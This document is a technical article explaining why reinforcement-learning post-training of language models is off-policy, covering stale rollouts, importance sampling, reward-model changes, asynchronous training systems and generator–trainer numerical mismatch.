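# Why RLHF-style post-training is off-policy: old rollouts, changing rewards and how to evaluate the result

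## The training loop, and what on-policy and off-policy mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. After pretraining, a model can continue text but can't reliably answer a question, so developers train it further, which is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic RLHF pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally improve the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model. A newer, related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), also samples and rates answers, but it rates them by checking whether they are correct, which works for mathematics, code and other tasks with a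 right answer.

Both methods run a loop in which the model produces answers and then learns from their scores. The textbook version assumes that the answers come from the model being trained and that the score measures what people want. In large training runs, usually neither assumption holds exactly. The answers often come from a somewhat older copy of the model. The reward model learned from answers that are older still, and developers may later replace it. Reinforcement learning researchers have long called the mismatch in the answers "off-policy", and they have methods for measuring and correcting it. The mismatch between the score and what people want needs separate treatment, though the two mismatches interact.

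### One pass through the loop

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole answer:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the model. When the model runs code or browses the web, the rollout is the whole episode, including the tool calls and their results.

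A pass begins with a prompt from the training set. The generator samples one or more rollouts, and a scorer gives each a numerical reward r(x, y). The learner subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected reward for that prompt, to get the advantage. A gradient step then changes the model's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The generator receives the new weights and the loop starts again.

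The scorer is often a reward model, a learned model that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Its training data are comparisons: annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, turns scores into a prediction of that choice,

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

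and training adjusts R until the annotators' actual choices are as probable as possible. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Only differences enter the formula, so a score has meaning only next to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The comparisons also cover only the kinds of answer that annotators saw. For anything unlike those, the score is an extrapolation.

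A verifier checks whether an answer is correct, while a reward model estimates how much people would like it. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used both to train the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics they used Math-Verify, a program that compares the final answer with a reference and can accept 2/4 where the reference has 1/2. For open-ended requests from chat logs they used a reward model, Athene-RM-8B. GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o then judged the open-ended answers, so the evaluation did not rely on the score that training had optimized.

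Most RLHF recipes also charge the policy for moving away from where it began. The objective becomes

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, β sets the price, and the KL divergence (the average of log(π/π₀) over π's own answers) measures how far one distribution is from the other. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, give the usual reasons for the penalty: it preserves abilities from pretraining, and it limits overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while a more trusted score stalls or falls. The penalty is easy to confuse with a correction for off-policy data. It measures distance from a fixed starting point. The off-policy question concerns a different distance, the one between the current policy and whichever copy wrote the latest answers.

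The gradient step itself needs a formula, and REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, supplies the simplest. Write J(π, r) for the average reward of policy π under reward r. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of J is itself an average over π's answers,

∇J = E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y | x)], with y sampled from π,

and the learner can estimate it from rollouts. The baseline b leaves this average unchanged, since ∇log π averages to zero under π, but a good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. The clause about sampling is where the on-policy requirement comes from: the answers have to come from the policy whose weights are about to change.

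Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts. It multiplies each token's advantage by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. It clips the objective so that moving the ratio far from 1 brings no further gain. A second network, the critic, supplies the baseline for the advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight pass a verifier, the mean is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no learning signal. *A First-Principles Derivation of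 LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. GRPO changes how a reward becomes an advantage.

### Behaviour policy and target policy

The training loop has two roles for a policy. The behaviour policy, μ, generates the data, and the target policy, π, is the one being trained or evaluated. Data are on-policy if μ and π are the same and off-policy if they differ. In offline training, all the data are collected before training starts.

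Training can be more or less off-policy. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the degree by changing N, the number of mini-batches the generator produces before the learner updates on them in turn. The first update is on-policy because the weights have not changed yet. The second is slightly off-policy, and with N = 64 the last update uses answers generated by weights that are 63 updates old. The number of updates between generating an answer and training on it is called staleness, or lag. They call training on recent but outdated answers "online but off-policy".

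Lanchantin and colleagues also varied how off-policy the training was, by copying the learner's weights to the generator every s updates, so that s = 1 is fully online and s = ∞ is offline. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers from any source. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the starting model scored 47.4% and offline training raised it to 53.7%. The runs that refreshed the generator scored between 57.2% and 58.9%, including one that refreshed it only every 100 updates. In this experiment, at least, never refreshing the generator hurt accuracy far more than refreshing it rarely.

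### Importance sampling and effective sample size

Old answers can still give information about the new policy, provided one reweights them. For any quantity f that depends on the answer,

E over π of f(y) = Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · f(y) = E over μ of w(y) f(y), with w = π/μ.

This is the importance-sampling identity, and w is the importance ratio of the whole answer. Taking f to be the reward gives an estimate of the new policy's average reward, and taking f to be the REINFORCE term gives an estimate of that average's gradient. The identity requires μ to give some probability to every answer that π can produce. If the old policy never produces a particular answer, reweighting can't add it to the data.

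The identity is exact, but it can be expensive in samples. An answer's ratio is a product over its tokens, so a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies out to about 21,000, and one such answer can drown the rest of the batch. Effective sample size puts a number on the loss. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, define it as the number of samples from the target distribution that would give an estimate as good as the weighted one. Nobody can usually compute that directly, so practitioners use an approximation,

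ESS ≈ N / (1 + Var(w)) ≈ 1 / Σ w̄ᵢ²,

where the w̄ᵢ are the weights after scaling them to sum to 1. Equal weights give N, and a single dominant weight gives a value close to 1.

### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and training has moved the policy from μ to π using a reward r. The developers later obtain a better reward r′, perhaps from a reward model trained on newer comparisons, and find that r badly overrated answer C.

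| Answer | Old policy μ | New policy π | Ratio π/μ | Training reward r | Later reward r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Each policy's average reward is the sum of each probability multiplied by its reward. For the old policy under the training reward, this is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The other three cells are calculated the same way.

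| | Training reward r | Later reward r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy μ | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| New policy π | 0.64 | 0.34 |

Training changed the policy only by moving 0.4 of the probability from A to C. The training reward scores C 0.7 higher than A, so the policy gained 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 under that reward. The later, better reward scores C only 0.1 higher than A, so the gain under it was 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Moving the same 0.4 from A to B would have gained 0.12 under either reward.

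Suppose only 100 old rollouts are available, in exact proportion to the old policy's probabilities: 60 of A, 30 of B and 10 of C. Their plain average reward under r is 0.36. With weights of 1/3, 1 and 5, the three answers contribute 4, 15 and 45. These sum to 64, and dividing by 100 gives 0.64, the new policy's average reward. The ten rollouts of C carry half the total weight. The average squared weight is 0.6/9 + 0.3 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.87, so the effective sample size is 100/2.87, or about 35.

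The figure of 35 is a rule of thumb, and Elvira and colleagues object to it on several grounds. One is that it ignores what is being estimated. In this example, the 100 old rollouts give about the same precision as 42 fresh ones for estimating the average of r, but about the same as 95 for r′, because C's score under r′ is close to the new policy's mean. (These figures come from the usual large-sample approximation to the variances, dividing by the sum of the weights.) The rule of thumb also uses only the weights that appear in the sample. With 20 old rollouts, there is a 12% chance that C never appears. A sample of 13 A and 7 B would then have a calculated effective size of 15, but the estimate of the new policy's training reward would be 0.39 instead of 0.64, because C, which makes up half of the new policy's output, is missing.

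In the same example, a learner that ignores the ratios can move an answer's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose the weights have already reached π and the learner takes another step on the old rollouts. B scores 0.5, above the old policy's average of 0.36, so the step makes B more likely. But the new policy averages 0.64, so an on-policy step would make B less likely. For a policy with one adjustable number per answer, B's component of the gradient is +0.042 without the ratios and −0.042 with them.

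Importance ratios work only within one column of the grid, though. They turn data from the old policy into an estimate for the new one under the same reward. Here they recover 0.64, but they can't be used to detect that the figure should be 0.34. Finding that error requires scoring the answers again.

### Splitting the change into a policy part and a reward part

A team that replaces its reward model in mid-project will often have two numbers to compare: the old model's score under the old reward, 0.36, and the new model's score under the new reward, 0.34. The model appears to have got slightly worse. Adding and subtracting the top-right cell of the grid separates the causes:

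J(π, r′) − J(μ, r) = [J(π, r′) − J(μ, r′)] + [J(μ, r′) − J(μ, r)]

−0.02 = +0.04 − 0.06

The policy improved by 0.04, but the new reward is stricter and lowers scores by 0.06. Filling the extra cell takes little work, since it only requires scoring the old model's stored answers with the new reward.

The split depends on the order. Going through the bottom-left cell instead gives a policy part of +0.28 and a reward part of −0.30, with the same total. The two policy parts differ by an interaction term, the sum over answers of (π − μ)(r′ − r). Here it is 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24 and comes entirely from C, the only answer whose probability and score both changed. The version that holds the better reward fixed is the one to use for judging whether training helped, because the 0.28 still contains the error in r. The interaction term is also worth computing, because a large negative value means that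 the policy moved towards the answers that the old reward overrated.

Shen and colleagues use the same distinction to classify training algorithms, according to whether a method changes which trajectories enter the update or the reward that weights them. They add that some failures involve both the trajectories and the reward, and that fixing only one does not resolve them.

### Why papers disagree about the label

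Published papers use "on-policy" inconsistently. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training engine, lists PPO and GRPO as on-policy algorithms. *LambdaPO* (2026) calls GRPO "an off-policy, critic-free version" of PPO. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) places typical GRPO training in a "low-staleness, near-on-policy regime".

Much of this comes from applying the label to different things. The REINFORCE gradient behind PPO and GRPO assumes answers sampled from the current policy, and in that sense Lanchantin and colleagues call PPO inherently on-policy, even though it tolerates a small lag. But the objectives of both algorithms also contain an importance ratio, which equals 1 on strictly on-policy data and makes a correction only once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues note that the usual justification for PPO's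 per-token ratios relies on per-token advantages, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. They found no equivalent proof for GRPO, so they ran it purely on-policy, without ratios.

In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe PPO and GRPO as "essentially on-policy methods", but then derive REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline without assuming anything about where the answers came from. They start by maximising the reward minus a KL penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from the current policy πₜ. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under πₜ by e^(r/τ) and rescales. For that policy, r(y) − τ log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) is the same for every answer, so they penalise squared differences in this quantity across a group of sampled answers. One gradient step on that penalty, starting from πₜ, is proportional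 to the average of (rᵢ − r̄) ∇log π(yᵢ), which is the REINFORCE update with a group-mean baseline.

The algebra holds for answers from any source, but the outcome of training depends on the source. Yao and colleagues say that their interpretation doesn't guarantee convergence to the best policy on arbitrary data, and they use a three-action example much like the one above to show that the plain update can settle on an inferior policy. Their result seems to show only that the update has a sensible meaning on old data, not that it follows the gradient of J there.

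The label "off-policy" is clearer when applied to a batch of data than to an algorithm, because it depends on which policy produced the tokens and which policy is now learning from them. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) states that the GRPO objective is effective while the data are fresh and the two policies are close, but that these conditions often don't hold in large-scale training.

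### When the loop really is on-policy

So the claim that post-training is off-policy has exceptions, and one can state them exactly. A loop is on-policy if the generator waits for each update before sampling again, the learner takes one update per batch, and the generation and training software give every token the same probability. If a fixed and correct verifier also supplies the score, the reward has no gap either. (Strictly, "off-policy" covers only the answers. It extends to the reward by analogy, because a reward model learns from one policy's answers and then grades another's.)

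The software condition is the least obvious. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded identical weights into a generation engine and a training engine and found that the two could assign very different probabilities to the same token, so a run meant to be on-policy was actually off-policy. The condition can be met. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a run in which the sampler and trainer matched bit for bit, with a KL divergence of exactly zero, and vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports the same result for an open-source run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

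Large production runs mostly generate rollouts asynchronously. The reinforcement learning system in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) processed more than 80 million rollout executions, with a configured capacity of up to 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training, so making either pool wait for the other would waste a lot of hardware. *GLM-5* (2026), *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *MintAct* (2026), which is about an agent that operates digital environments, also describe asynchronous systems. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one asynchronous stage and one synchronous one. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the generation and training engines can pick different sub-networks for the same token.

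| Run | Condition it drops | How |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM with TorchTitan | None on the policy side | Generator and trainer match bit for bit |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, GRPO on mathematics | Matching software | One library generates and another trains |
| Tian and colleagues | One update per batch | A few very large batches, each serving many updates |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, asynchronous chatbot | Synchronous generation; verifier | Learner trains on the previous round's answers; a reward model scores them |
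| *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, asynchronous stage | Synchronous generation; matching software | Answers lag by one step; experts can differ |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, synchronous stage | Matching software | Experts can differ, so the trainer replays the generator's choices |
| *GLM-5*, agent training | Synchronous generation | Generator gets new weights every K updates |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Synchronous generation | Weights can change in the middle of a rollout |
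| *MintAct* | Synchronous generation; matching software | Stale generator weights plus numerical differences |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Synchronous generation | Training, generation and tools run separately |

The verifier condition is harder to tabulate, because a verifier can stay unchanged and still be wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues had to filter their mathematics problems before an answer-matching program could score them. They removed proofs, which the program could not easily check, synthetic problems, whose reference answers might be incorrect, and multiple-choice questions, since a model can pick the right option without any useful reasoning. Keeping these problems would have put errors into the reward without changing the policy side of the loop.

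## How rollouts come to be older than the model they train

A rollout can become older than the model it trains at several stages, and the delays add up. Its batch may be used for several updates, it may take so long to generate that the weights change before it is done, it may wait in a queue once finished, or it may be stored and reused much later. Engineers accept these delays because avoiding them would leave expensive hardware idle.

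### Several updates on one batch

Even a loop that stops generating while it trains can have lag if it generates answers for several updates at once, because the later updates then train on answers from an older model. Generating in bulk is useful because a GPU generates text efficiently only when it works on many answers simultaneously. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on one H100 GPU and found that throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to 128. One update in the paper uses 1,024 answers, which is only 8 per GPU when spread over 128 GPUs. Generating enough for 32 updates at once gives each GPU 256.

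Each update on the same batch increases the lag between the rollouts and the model by one. If a team splits each generated batch into 4 mini-batches and makes one update on each, the lags are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

### Generating while training

Because answers vary in length, most of the hardware idles while a few very long ones finish, even with bigger batches. *Seer* (2025) reports that generation took 63–87% of each iteration in three production workloads, and that in a run with Qwen2-VL-72B a small number of extremely long groups accounted for nearly half of the generation time. *Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) reports that hardware utilisation is typically below 30% while the last long answers finish.

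The remedy is to generate the next batch while the learner trains on the last one, as Noukhovitch and colleagues did. In the example, the generator produces batch 2 with the weights from before the 4 updates on batch 1. Those weights are already 4 updates old when the learner starts on batch 2, so the mini-batches have lags of 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the average lag rises from 1.5 updates to 5.5. In general, if each batch has G mini-batches and is generated d batches ahead, mini-batch i, counting from 0, has a lag of dG + i. The time saved can be large, though. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured 97.0 seconds for a synchronous step on six GPUs and 26.2 seconds for a fully asynchronous one.

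Asynchronous systems usually split the GPUs into two pools, as *Motif 3* (2026) describes, but in the system behind *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), generation and training take turns on the same GPUs. Training interrupts generation as soon as there are enough samples, and the unfinished answers continue in the next round with the new weights.

Sending the generator new weights also takes time. *When Shards Fly* (2026) reports that each transfer stopped all 16 generation GPUs for about 7 seconds with the standard backend of veRL, a widely used training library, and for 1.0 to 1.3 seconds with a faster method. A team that finds these pauses too long can send new weights only every K updates, which adds at most K − 1 updates of lag.

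### Answers that outlast a weight update

Asynchronous systems, such as the one described in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), keep a constant number of answers in progress by starting a new one whenever one finishes. Many answers are therefore unfinished when new weights arrive, and the system needs a way to handle them.

The KV cache complicates updating the weights partway through an answer. The generation engine stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token in the context so that it doesn't have to process the whole context again for each new token. These results depend on the weights. When new weights arrive, the engine can rebuild the cache, keep the old cache, or finish the answer with the old weights before switching.

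| Treatment | Behaviour policy for one answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resume with a recomputed cache | A known sequence of policies, one per segment | Processing the whole context again at every update |
| Resume with the old cache | A hybrid that matches no saved checkpoint | Token probabilities shift away from those of the new weights |
| Finish on the old weights | One policy throughout | The late tokens are as old as the first |

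Take an answer of 3,000 tokens that starts under version 10 of the weights. Version 11 arrives after 1,000 tokens and version 12 after 2,000, and the learner uses the answer when it has reached version 13. If the engine resumes with a recomputed cache, the behaviour policy is the product

μ(y | x) = π₁₀(first 1,000 tokens) × π₁₁(next 1,000) × π₁₂(last 1,000),

with each factor conditional on the text before it. The lags are 3, 2 and 1. If the engine finishes on the old weights, μ is simply π₁₀ and every token has a lag of 3. The opening tokens are equally old either way. Resuming only makes the later ones fresher.

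*Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how AReaL, a fully asynchronous system, interrupts generation and recomputes the cache when an update arrives. Tong and colleagues point out that the computation this requires grows quickly with answer length. If an update arrives every K tokens, the attention layers process contexts of K, 2K, 3K and so on, and each pass takes computation proportional to the square of the context length. For an answer of L tokens, this sums to roughly L³/(3K), so doubling the length multiplies the computation by about eight. *History Rhymes* (2025) also lists frequent recomputation as one of the inefficiencies of full asynchrony.

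Keeping the old cache avoids this work. The new weights then use keys and values computed with the old weights, so the next token comes from neither policy. The engine can record the probability it used, but nobody can reproduce it later from a checkpoint. Piché and colleagues simulated the procedure on answers of up to 2,048 tokens, from three starting points in training. The KL divergence from the newest policy was only slightly higher with the old cache than with a fresh one. *Olmo 3* (2025) adopted their method and reports training up to four times faster on the same hardware without a loss of accuracy. The systems behind *Motif 3* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also keep their caches.

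The result may not carry over to long agent episodes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent whose model replaces some attention layers with a recurrent state, a running summary that it updates at every token. At a context of about 32,000 tokens, caches 10 updates old gave a KL divergence of 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ from the distribution with fresh caches, 5.7 times the numerical noise between processing the same context in one pass and in two. Attention caches and recurrent states contributed about equally, and Liu and colleagues therefore rebuild both after each refresh. They measured this effect on token probabilities, not on final accuracy. Still, their contexts were sixteen times longer than those of Piché and colleagues and their architecture was different, which is a good reason to repeat the test on one's own model before keeping old caches.

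Letting a generator finish its answers on the old weights avoids both recomputation and mixing weight versions within an answer. In *Laminar* (2025), each generator takes new weights when its own batch is complete. Answers typically finished fewer than 3 versions behind the learner, although no limit was configured. The scheduling pipeline whose paper contrasts it with AReaL also lets each generator complete its mini-batch first. Such systems must run several versions of the weights at once, which complicates the engineering.

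It is unclear whether resuming or finishing gives better data. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026) observe in a companion post, *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*, that the same hardware samples roughly the same number of tokens from each version either way. Resuming can put segments from several versions in one answer, whereas finishing uses one version for the whole answer. Both allow unbiased importance weighting in principle, though the old cache makes the weighting approximate if each token is assigned to a checkpoint. It is not yet known which has the lower variance, and Tong et al.'s experiments are still in progress.

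### Lag while generating and lag while waiting

A finished answer rarely goes straight to the learner. It waits until there are enough for a batch, and under GRPO it first waits for the other answers in its group. Li and colleagues separate the two delays. If version vₜ produced token t, the learner had reached version c when the answer finished, and it trains on the answer at version j, then the average lag over T tokens is

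(1/T) Σ (j − vₜ) = (1/T) Σ (c − vₜ) + (j − c).

The first term on the right is generation staleness and the second is waiting staleness. In the 3,000-token example, c is 12 and j is 13. Resuming gives an average lag of 2, with 1 from generation and 1 from waiting. Finishing on the old weights gives a lag of 3, with 2 from generation and 1 from waiting.

Published lags are not always comparable. *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training* (Dong, Goel and Yu, 2026) counts lag from an answer's first token, which would make the resumed answer's lag 3, not 2. A version can also cover more than one update. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the generator received new weights every four updates.

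Dong and colleagues derive approximate formulas for both parts, assuming that a full queue drops its oldest groups:

- generation lag ≈ C·M / (B · max(1, ρ))
- queue lag ≈ ρ if ρ < 1, and (2q + ρ − 1) / 2ρ if ρ > 1

Here C is the number of answers in progress, B is the number of answers per update, and q is the queue's capacity in batches. M is the expected length of the longest answer in a group divided by the mean length, and ρ is generation speed divided by training speed. In one run, C = 120, B = 240, M = 1.42 and ρ = 0.63. The formulas give a lag of 0.71 + 0.63 = 1.34, and the measured lag was 1.26. The largest error over six runs was 0.27.

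The lag depends on how uneven the answer lengths are. Their mean cancels out because longer answers slow generation and training in the same proportion. Prompts whose answers averaged 11,290 tokens with M = 1.29 gave a lag of 1.85, while prompts whose answers averaged 6,740 tokens with M = 1.68 gave 2.37. Queue size matters only if generation is faster than training. In a pair of such runs, cutting the queue from two batches to one reduced the lag from 3.09 to 2.01 and barely changed the time per step. Dong and colleagues recommend a one-batch queue and slightly too little generation capacity rather than too much.

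Discarding rollouts that exceed an age limit biases the data toward short answers, because long answers age most while the engine is still generating them. Dong and colleagues simulated a workload with very uneven lengths, in which the generated answers averaged 1,354 tokens and those kept under a limit of one update averaged 897. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) leaves systems with such filters out of its convergence analysis for this reason. Length bias can also arise without a filter, because short answers come back first and fill the first batches of an asynchronous run. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes discarding some of these short answers until the mix settles.

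A limit also does not determine how old the data actually are. Liu and colleagues limited lag to 4 updates, while their router sent 186 simultaneous requests to one generation engine and 8 to each of the others. Under the same limit, assigning work to the least busy engine cut the mean lag from 3.1 updates to 2.0 and the number of rollouts discarded as too old from 27 per update to fewer than one.

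### Controlling the pool

Li and colleagues based a control method, PACE, on the split between generating and waiting. A backlog doesn't help a fully busy learner, and every answer in it ages by one version per update. PACE therefore sets a target size for the pool of finished answers. If the pool holds N answers and the target is N*, PACE aims to reject a fraction (N − N*)/N, smoothed over time. It rejects nothing when the pool is at or below the target.

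PACE chooses what to reject by adding the full waiting staleness to a discounted generation staleness. It sets the discount by rescoring the part of an answer written before a weight refresh. If the new weights give those tokens nearly the same probabilities as the old weights, generation staleness counts for little. Ranking by age alone would discard too many hard problems, because prompt groups with lower accuracy tended to have older answers.

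They trained on mathematics problems and tested on six competition benchmarks:

| Average accuracy (%) | Single-turn, Qwen3-8B | Multi-turn with code execution, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07 | 45.06 |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.34 | 29.24 |
| Pool control, ranked by discounted generation staleness only | 36.15 | 44.18 |
| Pool control, ranked by plain age | 39.20 | 45.82 |
| Full PACE | 41.29 | 47.91 |

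The single-turn column is more convincing. Full PACE matched synchronous training while taking 28.2 seconds per step instead of 97.0, and Li and colleagues report that it needed 47.1% less GPU time to reach the same performance. The ranking mattered, since leaving out waiting staleness removed the whole gain.

The multi-turn gain over unfiltered training, 18.67 points, is harder to interpret. The PACE runs had four GPUs for generation and the unfiltered run had two, so filtering wasn't the only difference. All the figures come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its score on these same benchmarks. In the multi-turn setting, the synchronous run's checkpoints were 100 updates apart and the other runs' were 25 apart, so the synchronous run had fewer chances of a lucky high score over the same number of updates. The comparison also omits the one-batch queue that Dong and colleagues recommend,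 which would be a much simpler alternative to build if it worked as well.

### Deliberate replay

Some teams also reuse answers they have already trained on. Generation takes most of the time in many runs, so reusing an answer adds relatively little time. A stored success can also restore the learning signal that GRPO loses when every new attempt at a problem fails. According to Li and colleagues, ARPO, a method for agents that operate graphical interfaces, mixes fresh and replayed answers to reduce the number of groups of attempts that give no signal.

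The size of the store is the only natural limit on how far replayed rollouts can lag behind the model. A buffer can also cause some lag by accident. *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that answers left over after one update become more off-policy while they wait for the next.

### What to log

A team can reconstruct all of this afterwards only if the system records the right things during generation. A useful minimum is:

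- The weight version that produced each token, together with the learner's version when the answer finished and when training used it. These numbers give both parts of the lag. A single version tag per answer is not enough once weights can change in the middle.
- The log-probability of each sampled token, as the generation engine computed it at the time. Recomputing it in the training software gives a different number, even at identical weights.
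- The distribution of importance ratios, including the extremes. In the runs of Liu and colleagues, only about one token in 100,000 had a ratio above 2, but some ratios exceeded 500.
- The effective sample size, for tokens and for whole answers.
- The KL divergence between the generating and training policies. The average of log μ − log π over sampled tokens estimates it but can come out negative. With ω = π/μ, the average of ω − 1 − log ω has the same expected value and is never negative.

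The effective sample size can be much smaller when counted by answer than when counted by token. Suppose each token's ratio has a variance of 0.001. Counted by token, the effective sample size is 99.9% of the batch. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the average squared weight of a whole answer is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7, so the effective sample size counted by answer is 37% of the batch.

*Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), a guide to the corrections in veRL, suggests warnings when the effective sample size falls below 0.3 of the batch, the mean ratio leaves the range 0.5 to 2, or the KL divergence exceeds 0.1. These thresholds seem designed to catch gross failures. The KL divergence in Liu and colleagues' coding runs was around 10⁻⁴, so it could have risen a hundredfold without triggering the KL warning. A team would do better to learn which values are normal for its own healthy runs.

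### Why a lag in updates is not a distance

Lag is measured in updates, but updates differ in how far they move the policy. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the KL divergence is approximately ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in each direction. A higher learning rate makes Δθ larger at the same lag. The divergence also depends on whether the updates point in the same direction. Eight equal updates in the same direction give about 64 times the divergence of one, while eight in unrelated directions give about 8 times.

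A single lag figure for a whole run also doesn't show how lag varies between tokens. When Piché and colleagues updated the weights during generation, some tokens were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 49 updates. In their conventional run with 32 updates per batch, the oldest data had a lag of 31 updates. Yet the effective sample size with updates during generation stayed close to that of a conventional run with only 8 updates per batch. In the conventional runs with 16 and especially 32 updates per batch, it fell as training went on. The largest lags were in the earliest tokens of the longest answers, and most tokens were much more recent.

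*Stale but Stable* (2026) draws the same distinction and treats the log-ratio on the sampled tokens, not the configured lag, as the quantity that matters for optimisation. When Liu and colleagues doubled their cap on lag from 4 updates to 8, the mean age of the data rose only from 2.3 updates to 2.4, and the KL divergence did not rise.

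## When the generator and the trainer disagree at the same weights

A rollout can be off-policy with no lag at all. The generation engine and the training engine load the same weights, but they are different programs and compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. If μ(yₜ) is the generation engine's probability for token yₜ and π(yₜ) is the training engine's, the gap is

δₜ = log π(yₜ) − log μ(yₜ),

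and the token's importance ratio is e^δₜ. On-policy training needs δₜ = 0 for every token.

### Where the difference comes from

Computers round the result of each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In BF16, the 16-bit number format that most language-model training uses, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.0078 after rounding.

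*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives two reasons why the engines round differently. They use different kernels, the GPU routines for each operation, because the ones that are fast for generation don't suit training. The same kernel can also group its sums differently when the batch size changes. These differences accumulate over an answer. In *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the largest gap in an answer grew with the answer's length and with how differently the two engines split the model across GPUs.

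Quantisation widens the gap between the generator and the trainer. Some teams store the generator's numbers in 8 or even 4 bits to speed up generation. If the trainer stays at 16 bits, the generator is a coarser version of the model being updated.

Mixture-of-experts models have a further problem. They choose experts by ranking them, so a tiny rounding error can swap two candidates. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts each engine chose in a small 24-layer model. On average, the engines disagreed in 3.69 layers per position, and they agreed in every layer at only 8.0% of positions.

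### A small average and a long tail

The two engines give most tokens almost the same log-probability. The zero-mismatch study shows this at most positions in one sentence of a Qwen3-8B answer, "The problem states that there exist real numbers". At "that", however, the training engine gave its highest probability, 56%, to a colon followed by a line break. In a training run with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the mean of |δ| stayed small in each batch, but the largest values came near 1.0. A log-probability gap of 1.0 means that one engine's probability is about 2.7 times the other's. The paper also describes the 1.0 as a difference in probability, which would be a far larger mismatch. Yao and colleagues did find tokens to which one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other 0.

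Yu and colleagues measured the whole distribution of ε, the gap between the generator's and the trainer's log-odds, on about 12 million tokens for each of two models before any reinforcement learning. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).

| Size of the gap in log-odds | Qwen1.5-14B (no experts) | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B (experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.100 | 0.295 |
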